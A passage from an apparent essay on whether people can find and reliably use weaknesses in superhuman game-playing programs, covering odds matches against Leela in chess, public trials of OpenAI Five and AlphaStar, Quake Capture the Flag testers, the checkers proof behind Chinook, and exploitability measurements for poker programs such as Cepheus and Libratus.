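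Nakamura did better than his peers. Kaufman (2025), in *Finally, Hikaru vs LeelaKnightOdds match!*, reports that other players from the world's top 50 had scored 4% in 80 games against the same version, with no wins. Kaufman writes in *Hikaru completes trilogy with Leela* that Nakamura later tried again with Leela missing a rook and lost 9½ to 4½, which surprised him.

More time helps people a great deal. The forum thread *GM Joel Benjamin vs Leela Knight Odds Classical match* records that Benjamin, a former US champion who had advised IBM before the 1997 match, won his first two games and finished a point ahead. Leela Chess Zero's *Leela Odds Tournament in Jerusalem* (2025) estimates from the Jerusalem games that in slow chess, an extra rook would give an international master rated about 2400 an even match against Leela, and an extra knight would do the same for a strong grandmaster rated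 about 2600. If so, the very best players should still beat Leela with an extra knight and enough time, but they would have to play accurately. In Jerusalem, nobody who started a rook ahead won with an accuracy score below 97%, as measured by Stockfish, and some players lost with scores above 90%.

Leela does this by looking less far ahead. Kaufman (2025), in the Benjamin thread, explains that when Leela searches deeply from a knight down, it finds every move hopeless and picks the one that would hold out longest against Stockfish, often a dull move that makes the game easy for a human opponent. The volunteers therefore stopped the search at 20,000 positions per move in Benjamin's first games, at 30,000 afterwards, and at 800 when Leela started without its queen. At those limits, Leela still plays moves that a perfect opponent would refute but a person probably won't.

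So computers now use these methods against people. Leela Chess Zero's *Leela Odds Challenges on Lichess* (2026) reports that in the queen-for-knight games, Leela often headed for a closed position, where its opponents could not see how to win without giving material back. In more than 400 games at the slower blitz time limit, only Xiong won the $300 prize, and he had a losing record on his first day. The others could draw fairly easily, because Leela allowed repetitions while it was far behind, but draws did not count toward the prize.

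Unlike the players of 2008, one amateur looked for open positions. The blog post *Beating Leela Knight Odds With A Gambit By Paul Morphy* describes how he noticed that Leela followed ordinary opening theory even without a knight. He searched by trial and error for a sharp line in which the missing knight would matter most, and found it in an eighteenth-century gambit with a bad reputation. He won after several failed attempts. Even with three extra pawns in the endgame, he needed dozens of moves to finish.

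That win used a real habit of the program, but it can't count against the no-exploit standard because, as with Shin's two extra stones against KataGo, a win with a handicap gains nothing beyond the value of the starting position. The search limit also makes these programs far weaker than Leela or Stockfish at full strength. But the games do provide many attempts, more than a million by 6 December 2025. Restrepo, the blockade player of 2008, appears to have played over 3,400 against the queenless version alone. In January 2025 Kaufman counted nearly 1,700 games at knight odds since he had raised the search limit, of which the program had lost two, excluding losses to crashes. One loss was to a strong grandmaster who needed nearly 40 blitz games to get the win. If a simple trick worked against engines of this type in even games, some of these players would probably have come across a version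 of it.

### How hard anyone has looked

No known method lets a person reliably beat a current top chess engine from the normal starting position. But the same was true of the Go program KataGo until researchers trained an adversary against it.

Chess engines don't seem to have faced that test, since nobody appears to have published an adversary trained against Leela Chess Zero or Stockfish. In *Adversarial Policies Beat Professional-Level Go AIs*, a 2022 Reddit thread started by xutw21, Adam Gleave wrote that the team behind the Go attack planned to try something similar on Leela, but the team's later work was on Go. The method in *Approximate Exploitability* is general enough for chess, since it needs only a fixed opponent whose moves the attacker can query.

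There are reasons to expect such an attack to be harder in chess than in Go. An adversary would have to win more often than it lost, and draws would not be enough. The ring attack took over a hundred moves of quiet preparation on a board of 361 points, and chess offers less room and fewer waiting moves before pawns or pieces come into contact. The leading chess engines also differ more from each other than Go programs do. Leela, Stockfish and their rivals have played many thousands of games, and a bad habit in one is likely to lose it points against another. In Go, all the strong programs that researchers checked misjudged rings, so games between them did not reveal the problem. Still, tournament chess engines are designed to play well in general, and none searches for a bad strategy that happens to beat one opponent.

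For about two decades, skilled players searched for ways to beat chess programs, shared what they found, and won games with it. The same ideas now produce an occasional draw. Go had no comparable evidence in 2022. The chess record makes it unlikely that any of the old blockades still beats a full-strength engine, but it is weaker evidence against the kind of trick no person would think to try, such as the one the Go adversary found.

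## Video games: StarCraft II, Dota 2 and others

Chess players had about two decades to practise against programs that anyone could buy. The best-known video-game programs played the public for a few days or months, and some played only a handful of people, so their results depend heavily on how often each player could try again. A person who loses can change plans for the next game, while a program that has stopped learning will repeat its mistakes. In a Reddit question session hosted by team member nadipity in April 2019, OpenAI's Dota team said that human players' advantages include learning from game to game and knowing that they are facing a machine.

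### The one-on-one Dota bot of 2017

In Dota 2, two teams of five players defend bases in opposite corners of a map. Each player controls a hero, a character with special abilities. Weak computer-controlled soldiers, called creeps, march along three lanes towards the enemy base. Towers protect each base. A team wins by destroying the Ancient, the main building in the enemy base. In the one-on-one version, two heroes fight over a single lane, and a player wins by killing the other hero twice or destroying a tower.

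OpenAI trained a bot to play one-on-one Dota 2, mainly by self-play, and tested it on professionals in August 2017. According to OpenAI's *More on Dota 2* (2017), the bot beat Arteezy, a top player, 10–0, then Sumail, the best one-on-one player, 6–0, and then Dendi, a former world champion, 2–0. Sumail called it unbeatable, although he won two of three games against the previous day's version.

OpenAI also set up the bot at The International, the game's annual championship, and let people try to beat it by any means. They played more than 1,000 games and found three kinds of exploit:

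- A player repeatedly lured the bot's creeps away as they appeared. Dozens of them ended up chasing the player around the map, and the bot's tower eventually fell.
- A player bought two cheap items that made the hero much faster than the bot's at the start, killed the bot early, and used the head start to kill it again.
- A player killed the bot at the very beginning by landing three to five spells in quick succession.

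The third method takes great skill. The players who managed it had ratings between 6,000 and 7,000, while 58% of all players are below 3,000. Luring creeps is a clear case of a human-simple exploit, since it takes little skill and relies on the bot's failure to cope with an odd situation. OpenAI gives no win rates, so it is unclear how often luring worked, and the machine-learning researcher Irpan (2019) notes that the public played an older version of the bot. Still, the visitors played over a thousand games in total, far more than the six on which Sumail based his verdict.

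OpenAI had already fixed one weakness that week. The professional Pajkatt had beaten an early version of the bot by baiting it into a fight and then healing himself with an item that no player had bought so early in its training games. OpenAI added the item to training and expected to fix the other exploits in a similar way.

### OpenAI Five and the public trial

OpenAI built OpenAI Five to play the full game of Dota 2, with five copies of one neural network each controlling a hero. *Dota 2 with Large Scale Deep Reinforcement Learning* (Berner, Brockman and colleagues, 2019) describes ten months of training. The system played 80% of its games against its latest version and 20% against older ones. It supported only 17 of the 117 heroes and excluded a few items that let a player control several units at once.

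On 13 April 2019, OpenAI Five beat OG, the reigning world champions, 2–0. It had also beaten three other professional teams 2–0 in private. When an interviewer asked OG's N0tail whether his team could win one game out of five, he said they certainly could, and that over 50 games they would start winning "very very reliably". He thought the system had exploitable flaws in how it handled vision (what each side can see of the map). Irpan, who relays the interview, expected a member of the public to find a gimmick that worked.

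OpenAI (2019) opened the system to the public from 18 to 21 April, for 78 hours in all, to find out how far people could exploit it or beat it reliably. Berner and colleagues explain that a single show match, even against world champions, could not settle this. In a forum thread started by gwern, one commenter also considered the search for flaws more interesting than the match. The commenter believed that people had found it impossible to discover flaws in AlphaGo and suspected that its search protected it. (KataGo also searches, and lost to an amateur four years later.)

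OpenAI Five played 7,257 competitive games against 3,193 teams and won 7,215 of them, or 99.4%. In 3,140 of those wins, the human team abandoned the game, sometimes before the first move. Berner and colleagues count these as wins because people usually left when they were losing. Excluding them barely changes the win rate, which becomes 99.0% (4,075 of 4,117 games).

A more serious limit is that the average team played only 2.3 games, when N0tail had asked for 50. Many teams shared what they learned, and ONE Esports describes discussion threads and chat servers devoted to beating the system. But few had time to practise a plan, notice where it failed and try again.

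### Where the 42 losses came from

The defeats were far from evenly spread. GamesBeat's *OpenAI’s Dota 2 bot defeated 99.4% of players in public matches* and Engadget's *OpenAI's 'Dota 2' bot won 7,215 games against humans in three days* (2019) both report one team with ten wins and three with three. GamesBeat adds four teams with two wins. If everyone else who won did so once, the distribution looks like this:

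| Wins per team | Teams | Wins in total |
|---|---|---|
| 10 | 1 | 10 |
| 3 | 3 | 9 |
| 2 | 4 | 8 |
| 1 | 15 | 15 |
| Total | 23 | 42 |

Sources disagree on how many teams won. GamesBeat gives 115 winning players, which makes 23 teams of five, while Player.One gives 22 teams and Berner and colleagues give 29. The count of 29 cannot fit the press figures, because the four most successful teams would leave only 23 wins for the other 25. Perhaps the paper counted a changed line-up as a new team. On the press figures, eight teams were responsible for 27 of the machine's 42 losses, and one team for nearly a quarter.

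Most of the teams that beat OpenAI Five still lost most of their games against it. GamesBeat reports a 24% win rate for teams with at least one win. If that figure combines all of those teams' games, they played about 175, or 2.4% of the total, and OpenAI Five won about 133 of them. It won all of the remaining 7,082 or so games.

The team with ten wins won them in a row, led by a player whom Player.One identifies as "ainodehna". A team with a 24% chance of winning each game would win a given run of ten less than once in a million times, so this team had found a method that the others had not. OpenAI Five may have had very little chance against the team by then, although it isn't clear how many games the team had lost while working it out.

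This could not show up in the system's overall win rate, because ten games are 0.14% of 7,257. Without them, the win rate would have been 99.6% instead of 99.4%. As with the trick in the invented club, it would have fallen sharply only if the method had spread.

### How the ten-win team did it

According to ONE Esports, the players split up, attacked undefended buildings in different lanes and avoided team fights, a style known as split-pushing. They intercepted the system's creeps on the way to the players' base, which weakened the system's attacks because buildings in Dota are much harder to damage when no attacking creeps are near. They used invisibility to escape ambushes and to strike buildings before running away. They bought items that do extra damage to buildings, and once the Ancient was exposed, they destroyed it before the system returned to defend it.

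This plan suited the opponent. According to Berner and colleagues, OpenAI Five relied heavily on large group battles, and early in its training it fell far behind whenever the other side avoided fights. It learned almost entirely by playing present and past versions of itself, which also tended to fight, so it probably had little practice against a team that didn't.

Invisibility also fits N0tail's complaint about vision. Players detect invisible heroes with special items, including wards, which they place on the map. In the session nadipity hosted, the developers said that hand-written rules decided when OpenAI Five bought wards. The system had learned where to place them, but much less well than the developers expected. Greg Brockman, then OpenAI's chief technology officer, acknowledged that more training would not fix the scripted parts but thought the system could learn to deal with invisibility.

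OpenAI had switched off training during the trial. WIN.gg's *OpenAI bots defeat thousands of human teams in OpenAI Arena* reports that every team therefore faced the same version of the bots, and that teams repeated whatever had worked.

Brockman told GamesBeat that nobody had found the "easy-to-execute exploits" common in hand-programmed bots. That is probably true, but it is a weaker claim than saying nobody found any exploit. Split-pushing is ordinary good play, while the use of invisibility and the undefended Ancient depended on particular errors. The method also seems to have required strong players, since those who won a game had an average rating of 6,500. A professional team from Thailand was the first to win, after 459 games. Ten wins in a row are good evidence that one skilled team could beat this version reliably, but there is no comparable evidence that an ordinary team could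 have copied the method, as amateurs copied the ring attack in Go.

The limited choice of heroes may have protected the system. A commenter in gwern's thread pointed out that the heroes best suited to split-pushing were not among the 17 available. Seventeen heroes allow 6,188 teams of five, while 117 allow more than 167 million. One Reddit user compared stopping at 17 to Deep Blue mastering one line of a chess opening and declaring victory. OpenAI's developers replied that, in experiments, the system soon played newly added heroes fairly well, which suggested that the network could transfer what it had learned. Their reply answers a doubt about average strength, but each new hero would also have given opponents more ways to look for a weakness.

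### AlphaStar and a new opponent every game

DeepMind's AlphaStar plays StarCraft II, in which each player gathers resources, builds bases and armies, and tries to destroy the opponent's buildings on a mostly hidden map. Players choose one of three races, Protoss, Terran or Zerg, each with different units.

In December 2018 AlphaStar beat the professional TLO 5–0, with TLO playing Protoss, not his usual race. A week later it beat MaNa, a higher-ranked Protoss specialist, by the same score. MaNa then won a live game on 24 January 2019, which made AlphaStar's record 10–1 (Korzekwa, 2019, *The unexpected difficulty of comparing AlphaStar to humans*).

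Those 11 games involved 11 different agents. DeepMind had trained hundreds of versions against each other in a kind of tournament, with incentives to build different units, and picked the most successful. A player who noticed a flaw in one game therefore could not test it against the same agent in the next. *Have Hope, Humanity* (Newcomb, 2019) reports that TLO defended MaNa's play by saying how hard it is to face an unfamiliar opponent that doesn't play like a human. The ten wins show how AlphaStar did in first encounters, but not whether MaNa could have learned to beat those agents after a few games against each.

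Rotating the agents can also be a defence if the rotation is part of the system. Suppose one attack wins 90% of games against agent A and 10% against agent B, and another attack does the reverse. Either agent alone is badly exploitable, but if the system picks one at random and the opponent can't tell which, each attack wins only half the time. The defence fails if the opponent can identify the agent by scouting its base early. Professionals might well have learned to do that over a few hundred games against the same small set of agents, but they played only five or six.

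MaNa's win shows that a player can sometimes try an exploit repeatedly within a single game. He flew a transport with a couple of powerful units to the edge of AlphaStar's base and attacked. AlphaStar brought its whole army home to deal with them, though a small part of it would have been enough. MaNa loaded his units and flew away. When the army left, he returned, and AlphaStar reacted the same way. Meanwhile, he built up the army that won the game.

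The 11th agent had to move a camera around like a human player, while the ten earlier agents could see everything visible on the map at once. It had also had only half as much training. Because of these differences, its loss doesn't show that the earlier agents had the same weakness. Korzekwa suspects that the 11th agent's handicaps mainly explain the loss, but one game is too little to tell.

### Training against exploiters

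DeepMind's later version of AlphaStar addressed such weaknesses in training. In self-play, an agent can go round in circles, learning to beat its current opponent while forgetting how to beat an earlier one. It can also keep flaws that no copy of itself exploits. DeepMind therefore trained a league of agents with different roles. The main agents were meant to beat all opponents. Other agents, called exploiters, trained either to beat only the current main agents or to find weaknesses shared across the league. Exploiters did not have to be good all-round players. When one found a weakness, the main agents learned to defend against it by playing that exploiter.

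An exploiter works like the adversary that researchers later trained against KataGo, except that its target keeps learning. Berner and colleagues note that OpenAI Five had nothing comparable, contrasting its self-play with AlphaStar's league. But an exploiter can still miss weaknesses. *FootsiesGym* (2026), a research benchmark based on a simplified fighting game, describes a related problem. Some training methods that keep an agent's play varied, so that opponents can't easily exploit it, may also eliminate valuable moves that are hard to discover. An agent whose training partners never use such a move gets no practice against it.

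In July 2019 DeepMind began testing AlphaStar on StarCraft's public ranking system in Europe. In October it reported in the journal *Nature* that the program had reached Grandmaster, the highest league, with all three races, and ranked above 99.8% of active players. These agents had a camera restriction and tighter limits on their actions. The result is strong evidence that AlphaStar was better than nearly all players on average, but it doesn't show whether training against the exploiters had removed the weaknesses that people could exploit. Opponents had agreed to the trial in advance, but AlphaStar played anonymously, so most of them did not know when they were facing it, and they could not ask for another game.

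Serral, the 2018 world champion, lost to AlphaStar by four games to one at the BlizzCon fan convention in November 2019. He did not have his own equipment or a chance to warm up, and two of the four losses were close. In the game he won, AlphaStar played Terran and built units suited to stopping an early Zerg attack. Serral reached the late game with more powerful units, but AlphaStar kept building the units it had started with until it lost. Perhaps the league's Zerg agents never learned to play the late game well, so the Terran agents never had to learn to counter it.

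A much less famous player at the same event won seven games out of ten, also without his own equipment. Ten games is a small sample, and the two players may have faced different mixtures of agents. Still, we would expect this result if experience against a program matters more than ranking among humans. He never played another hundred games, but if he had and had improved, AlphaStar would have failed the no-exploit standard only a few days after DeepMind announced its Grandmaster result.

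### Speed and fairness

The main dispute over AlphaStar's first matches was about speed, which StarCraft players measure in actions per minute. In the second game against MaNa, AlphaStar averaged 180 and MaNa averaged 270. But MaNa's fastest moments came early and were largely inconsequential switching between groups of units, while AlphaStar concentrated its actions in battles and executed them with perfect accuracy. In each of its wins over MaNa, it sustained close to 500 actions per minute, or more, for at least five seconds. Korzekwa found no clear case of a professional exceeding about 450 in combat, and concludes that the advantage probably mattered a good deal.

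AlphaStar's speed matters to whether the contest was fair and to what its wins reveal about its strategy, but it doesn't determine whether people can exploit the program. A machine with superhuman reflexes and no usable weakness would meet the no-exploit standard even if the match were unfair. But speed may hide weaknesses by letting a program win battles it would otherwise have lost through poor planning. If developers slow such a program down, they may have to test it for exploits again.

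### Twelve hours of Capture the Flag

DeepMind arranged a better test of repeated play in Quake III Arena, a game in which players see the world through their character's eyes. In its Capture the Flag mode, each team has five minutes to carry the other's flag back to its own base as many times as it can, and players can tag opponents to knock them out temporarily. *Human-level performance in first-person multiplayer games with population-based deep reinforcement learning* (Jaderberg, Czarnecki and colleagues, 2018) describes training a population of 30 agents together on randomly generated maps.

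In an ordinary tournament, teams of two people captured on average 16 fewer flags per game than teams of two agents. The researchers then asked two professional games testers to look for weaknesses. The testers could talk freely and played continuously against a fixed pair of agents. After 12 hours of practice, they won only 25% of games and drew 6.3%.

Twelve hours allows up to 144 five-minute games, far more than OG or MaNa had. Counting a draw as half a win, the testers scored about 0.28, well below the 0.5 that each side would get if both played perfectly. In the sense used for Go, the two testers had not found an exploit. They did much better than the tournament teams, in which two people playing together never beat two agents. But the testers were different people from the tournament players, so practice may not explain the whole improvement.

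This is the right kind of test, because people whose job was to find flaws had many attempts against a fixed opponent. But two testers can't rule out an exploit that somebody else would find, and 12 hours is short compared with the years that players devote to a popular game. The agents also had physical advantages. They hit their targets 80% of the time, compared with 48% for humans, and reacted to a newly visible opponent in about half the time humans took. When Jaderberg and colleagues reduced the agents' accuracy to a human level, the agents still won more often than people did, but the researchers did not repeat the 12-hour test under those conditions.

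### Systems that left before anyone could settle the question

Before the public trial began, OpenAI announced that it was retiring OpenAI Five as a competitor. In the session that nadipity hosted, players asked the developers to keep the system online. The developers answered that each update to Dota would leave it further behind unless they retrained it. They agreed they could run it on an old version of the game, but that would take maintenance and make it harder for the public to take part. Running a game took only 32 processor cores, so computing power for the games was not the main obstacle.

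So nobody could find out whether the ten-win method would have spread or whether N0tail was right about the 50 games. In May and June 2019 OpenAI trained a new version, Rerun, from scratch, and it won more than 98% of its games against OpenAI Five. Berner and colleagues report no public trial of Rerun. Because it learned by the same kind of self-play, its wins over OpenAI Five are weak evidence of how it would have coped with a human team that split up and stayed invisible.

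AlphaStar's public games also ended in 2019. DeepMind did not leave its Grandmaster agents available for practice, so professionals never played the long series of games against them that might have shown whether the exploiter agents had already found the important weaknesses.

### Later agents in smaller games

*VGC-Bench* (2025) found much the same pattern when it tested agents against people in competitive Pokémon battles, in which each player commands a team of creatures and cannot see all of the opponent's choices. The best agent won all five matches against an intermediate player, two of five against an advanced player, and some against an expert who had qualified for the world championships. The players reported that the agent was very strong at first, but that strong opponents could adapt and beat it after enough games.

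The researchers also trained a program to exploit the best agent for each of four sizes of team pool. After three million training steps, it won nearly 100% of games against all four. As in Go, this result measures what another program can do, but the players' reports suggest that people could find weaknesses too. The fighting game in *FootsiesGym* can run in a web browser, so researchers could let people play a fixed agent as often as they liked. People had that kind of access to OpenAI Five for only 78 hours.

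## Checkers and poker: games in which mathematics can settle the question

In Go, chess and video games, the claim that nobody can exploit a program depends on how hard people have tried. For checkers and one form of poker, researchers have calculated how well the best possible opponent could do against the program. No opponent can exceed that limit through practice or a new trick.

### Chinook and Marion Tinsley

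*Checkers Is Solved* (Schaeffer, Burch and colleagues, 2007) recounts that a program by the computing pioneer Arthur Samuel won a single game against a capable player in 1963. Later retellings exaggerated this win until some people claimed that checkers was solved, long before it was.

In 1989 Schaeffer's group at the University of Alberta began building a much stronger program, Chinook, to challenge the world champion, Marion Tinsley. Tinsley had lost three games between 1950 and 1991. In his 1992 title match against Chinook, he won four games, lost two and drew 33.

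Before the rematch in August 1994, Tinsley said he had worked out Chinook's weaknesses and could exploit them. But he had studied an older version, and the developers had since changed how the program evaluated positions and given it a far larger library of openings, which they kept out of its public games. The first six games were draws. Tinsley then withdrew because of illness and died the following April, so nobody found out whether his ideas would have worked.

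In 1994 and 1995 Chinook lost only one of 196 games against masters, grandmasters and commercial programs, and that loss happened because a programmer had written "and" where the code needed "or". Chinook was by then superhuman on average, but nobody could tell from this record whether Tinsley had been right about its weaknesses.

### How the proof works

Checkers has about 5 × 10^20 possible positions, too many to examine one by one, so Schaeffer and colleagues worked forward from the starting position and backward from the end of the game.

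A program worked backward from the end of the game, listing every position with one piece on the board, then every position with two, and so on up to ten. Play from any of these positions eventually reaches a position with fewer pieces, whose result the program has already recorded, or repeats, which makes a draw. The program could therefore label each position as a win, a loss or a draw. The finished databases cover 39 trillion positions.

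A second program searched forwards from the starting position until every line of play it needed reached a position in the databases. Players must capture whenever they can, which made the search easier because the number of pieces falls quickly.

The search could also skip most lines of play. Black moves first and has seven possible opening moves. To prove that Black can at least draw, the researchers needed to find only one good opening move and check all seven of White's replies to it. To prove that Black can't force a win, they needed to find only one reply to each of Black's seven opening moves that keeps White from losing. The same shortcut applies on later turns. If every position offered eight moves and a game lasted 40 turns, a full search would cover 8^40 positions, but the shortcut can reduce this to about 8^20. The researchers had to settle only 19 of the roughly 300 ways to play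 the first three moves.

Chinook's fallible evaluations guided the search. The program first treated any score above a threshold as a win and any equally bad score as a loss, and built an outline of the proof on that assumption. It then raised the threshold step by step until only real wins and losses counted. The forward search examined roughly 10^14 positions, or about one in five million possible positions.

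The result was a draw, as grandmasters had long expected. Such a long computation could contain an error, and the team had found wrong entries in some of its early databases after the 1992 match. For the proof, they checked all the results for consistency, and others independently verified some parts. They also argue that one wrong result deep in the search would almost certainly not change the answer, because to do so it would have to affect every step back to the starting position.

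### What the proof guarantees

The proof supplies a strategy that never loses, whichever colour the program plays. Its exploitability is zero, so its human-simple exploitability cannot be above zero. Researchers trained an adversary that beat KataGo, but no adversary could beat this strategy. Schaeffer says in Discover's *The Next Jump in Artificial Intelligence* that no living person can ever beat the full program, though someone who played perfectly might draw.

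The guarantee applies to the strategy, so a program that implements it incorrectly could still lose. It also applies to games that begin from the normal starting position. Tournament players find that position boring, so they choose the first three moves at random, and the proof did not need to settle every opening they use.

The proof also doesn't guarantee that the program will beat anyone. If the opponent makes a losing mistake, the stored proof may not show how to win, because the researchers only needed to prove the draw. Chinook's wins against people came from its ordinary search, which looked for drawn positions that were hard for a human to hold. In a 1994 test match, it beat the official world champion, Derek Oldbury, by three wins to none, with nine draws. In each win, Chinook had announced a draw before Oldbury made a mistake.

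Schaeffer and colleagues write that solving checkers would establish "once and for all" that computers are better than all fallible humans. That conclusion needs both the proof and Chinook's playing record.

### Counting mistakes in Connect Four and Chomp

When a game has a perfect solver, researchers can also measure how far a strong program falls short. Kong, Ram and Yu (2026), in *AlphaZero in Sparsely Rewarded Games*, trained programs by AlphaZero's method, self-play with search, and compared their moves with a solver's. They used two games:

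- In Connect Four, players drop discs into an upright grid and try to line up four of their own.
- In Chomp, players take turns choosing a square on a rectangular board and removing it along with everything below it and to its right. Whoever has to take the poisoned top-left square loses.

| Game | Games without a mistake | Best moves in full games | Best moves from random positions |
|---|---|---|---|
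| Connect Four | 0 of 60 | 78.5% | 58.9% |
| Chomp, 9 × 10 | 0 of 60 | 60.9% | 50.0% |
| Chomp, 10 × 11 | 0 of 60 | 47.4% | 40.0% |

On both Chomp boards, the program made a mistake on the first move of every game. The Connect Four figures may overstate that program's errors, because the solver ranks quick wins above slow ones, and some "mistakes" may only have delayed a win. But in a sample game the position changed repeatedly between won, drawn and lost, so some mistakes were real.

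Kong and colleagues describe their programs as strong, but they measured them against solvers, not people. The results therefore show that AlphaZero's method can produce strong play that is far from perfect, but not how many mistakes a superhuman program such as KataGo makes.

As in chess, a mistake helps the opponent only if the opponent can exploit it. On a square Chomp board this is easy, because the first player can win by taking the square diagonally next to the poisoned one and then copying each of the opponent's moves on the other side of the diagonal. In sample games on square boards, the program found a winning move whenever there was one. Nobody knows a comparably simple rule for a 9 × 10 board, so a person might be unable to exploit the program's bad first move there.

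The researchers also trained versions that learned from the solver's answers. In Connect Four, the share of best moves rose to 84.9%, but the new version still played no perfect games. On the 10 × 11 Chomp board, the new version played all 60 games perfectly, but it chose a best move in only 29 of 35 random positions. Like the checkers strategy, it could play correctly from the start of the game without having a correct move for every other position.

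### Why poker needs chance and many hands

In two-player Texas hold'em, each player receives two private cards, and five shared cards appear in stages. Between stages, the players can bet, match a bet (call) or give up the hand (fold). A player who plays predictably gives the opponent information about their own private cards.

Suppose the pot holds one chip, and Alice is equally likely to have a hand that beats Bob's or one that loses to it. She knows which, and he doesn't. She can bet one more chip, and Bob must then call or fold. If she doesn't bet, they compare hands.

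- If Alice bets only with the winning hand, Bob can fold whenever she bets. She wins the one chip half the time, an average of 0.5 chips.
- If she always bets, Bob can always call. She gains two chips with the winning hand and loses one with the other, again an average of 0.5.
- If she always bets with the winning hand and bluffs with half of her losing hands, chosen at random, she averages 0.75 whether Bob calls or folds.

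Neither player can do better than this against perfect play, so each predictable plan has an exploitability of 0.25 chips. A Nash equilibrium is a pair of strategies in which neither player can gain by changing only their own. According to Li and colleagues, AlphaZero-style search can't minimise exploitability in games with hidden information, so poker programs have mostly used other methods.

Poker results also depend heavily on luck. Players count winnings in big blinds (the larger of the two forced bets that start a hand), and researchers often use thousandths of a big blind, or mbb. *Heads-Up Limit Hold'em Poker Is Solved* (Bowling, Burch and colleagues, 2017) puts the standard deviation of a single hand at about 5 big blinds in limit hold'em, where bet sizes are fixed. It also mentions 50 mbb per hand as a common target for a professional playing a weaker opponent.

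Luck in a single hand is thus about 100 times as large as the edge a professional hopes for. The two would have to play (1.64 × 5 / 0.05)², or about 27,000, hands for the edge to add up to 1.64 standard deviations, the usual threshold in a one-sided test. Winning one hand, or even one evening, is almost no evidence that a player has found an exploit.

### Cepheus and a lifetime of play

Bowling and colleagues built Cepheus, a program for two-player limit hold'em, and first published the result in 2015. The game has 3.19 × 10^14 situations in which a player must make a decision, and they computed a strategy for all of them.

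Cepheus learned by minimising regret. At each decision, the method keeps a running total of how much more each action would have earned than the strategy did, and chooses actions in proportion to their positive totals. As two copies play each other repeatedly, their strategies approach a Nash equilibrium. Cepheus used a version that resets any negative total to zero, so it returns to an action that did badly at first as soon as that action proves useful. The computation took 68.5 days on 4,800 processor cores.

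They then calculated the strategy's exploitability exactly by working out the best possible reply to it. Against that reply, Cepheus would lose 0.986 mbb per hand, averaged over both seats at the table. Unlike the lower bounds for Go, this number is the most that any opponent could win on average.

Since it is slightly above zero, the game is not solved exactly. Bowling and colleagues call it "essentially solved" because a lifetime of play could not reliably tell the strategy from a perfect one. They imagine someone playing 200 hands an hour, 12 hours a day, every day for 70 years:

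200 × 12 × 365 × 70 = 61,320,000 hands.

The luck in separate hands partly cancels out, so the standard deviation of the average result is 5 big blinds divided by the square root of the number of hands. The smallest edge this lifetime of play could detect with 95% confidence is therefore

1.64 × 5 / √61,320,000 ≈ 0.00105 big blinds, or 1.05 mbb, per hand.

The researchers round this to 1 mbb, and Cepheus falls just below it. After 70 years, a perfect exploiter should be about 60,000 big blinds ahead, but the standard deviation is about 39,000, so the exploiter still has about a 6% chance of having lost money. After the first year, that chance would be 43%. In the University of Alberta's *poker playing program knows when to fold em* (2015), Bowling says such players "still cannot be certain they are actually winning".

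This definition limits how long the opponent can play but not how skilfully, whereas the no-exploit standard allows any number of games but only strategies that a person can learn. Cepheus easily meets the no-exploit standard in practice. There might be a tiny exploit simple enough for a person to learn, but nobody could use it to win reliably, and a person could not play the best counter-strategy without error.

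The researchers also put Cepheus online, where visitors could play it and inspect its strategy. Over about two years, people using 39,564 usernames played more than 3.5 million hands and lost an average of 170 mbb per hand. To separate skill from luck, the researchers ranked the 821 most active usernames by their results on half of their hands, then measured their results on the other half. Even the top fifth lost 87 mbb per hand. These visitors may not have included many professionals, but the guarantee applies to any opponent.

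A safe strategy may miss potential winnings against weak players because it does not adapt to their mistakes. In *AlphaExploitem*, Murgoci, Spaan and Oren (2026) trained a program that remembers earlier hands against the same opponent. In Leduc hold'em, a form of poker with a six-card deck, it won about one big blind per hand from deliberately flawed opponents, roughly twice as much as a similar program without that memory.

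### Beating professionals while remaining exploitable

Because they could calculate exploitability in limit poker, Bowling and colleagues could compare it with how well earlier programs actually played.

| Program | Exploitability (mbb per hand) | Average loss to Cepheus (mbb per hand) |
|---|---|---|
| Polaris, 2008 | 235 | 22 |
| Hyperborean, 2009 | 441 | 19 |
| Hyperborean, 2011 | 106 | 8 |
| CFR-BR, 2012 | 37 | 9 |
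| Cepheus, 2014 | 0.986 | 0 |

Polaris narrowly beat professionals in a 2008 match, but a perfect exploiter could have won 235 mbb per hand from it, nearly five times the 50 that professionals aim to win. The 2009 Hyperborean did slightly better than Polaris against Cepheus but was almost twice as exploitable. Its designers had computed its strategy in separate pieces, which allowed more detail but gave no guarantee about the worst case.

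These figures don't show that a person could have found and played the best replies to the older programs.

### No-limit poker

In no-limit hold'em, players can bet any amount up to all their chips. The version used in the Annual Computer Poker Competition has more than 10^160 decision points, far too many for the calculation that measured Cepheus.

In 2015, a team of professionals beat the program Claudico at this game by 91 mbb per hand. Two years later, Libratus, built by Noam Brown and Tuomas Sandholm, beat professionals. Carnegie Mellon University's *Carnegie Mellon Artificial Intelligence Beats Top Poker Pros* reports that it played four leading professionals for 20 days in Pittsburgh, ending on 30 January 2017. After 120,000 hands, Libratus was ahead by $1,766,250 in chips, or 147 mbb per hand. This is strong evidence that it was better on average than these four players.

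Libratus started from a strategy for a simplified version of the game. Brown and Sandholm's *Superhuman AI for heads-up no-limit poker* explains that the program then worked out a more detailed strategy for the rest of the hand as play went on. A third component, described in Brown and Sandholm's *Libratus* (2017), extended the original strategy based on what opponents did. The professionals had an average of 30,000 hands each to look for weaknesses, but the program could also learn from their attempts. Their defeat is therefore evidence about the whole system, including its updates, and does not show that the original strategy had no exploitable weaknesses.

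Around the same time, Lisý and Bowling (2017), in *Eqilibrium Approximation Quality of Current No-Limit Poker Bots*, tested other leading programs against a simple opponent called local best response. This opponent has access to the program's strategy, so it can look up how the program would act with each possible hand. Each time the program acts, local best response updates the probability of each hidden hand. It then chooses its own action by looking one step ahead, assuming that nobody will bet again.

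If there is nothing to call, it values a bet of a chips at

f · P + (1 − f) · (w · (P + a) − (1 − w) · a),

where P is the pot, f is the probability that the program folds, and w is the probability of winning if it calls. Suppose the pot is 10 chips, a bet of 10 makes the program fold half the time, and local best response wins 30% of the hands in which the program calls. The bet is worth 0.5 × 10 + 0.5 × (0.3 × 20 − 0.7 × 10) = 4.5 chips. If it would win 40% of the time without betting, checking is worth only 4, so it bets.

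Lisý and Bowling tried several versions of this opponent. The table shows the most that any version won from each program, so the true exploitability is probably higher.

| Program tested | Winnings of local best response (mbb per hand) |
|---|---|
| Hyperborean 2013 | 5,062 |
| Hyperborean 2014 | 4,789 |
| Slumbot 2016 | 4,020 |
| Act1 2016 | 3,302 |

A player who always folded would lose only 750 mbb per hand. Slumbot and Act1 had finished second and third in the 2016 competition, where no match between the top three was decided by more than 24 mbb per hand. These close results made the programs look almost equally strong, but all of them were badly exploitable.

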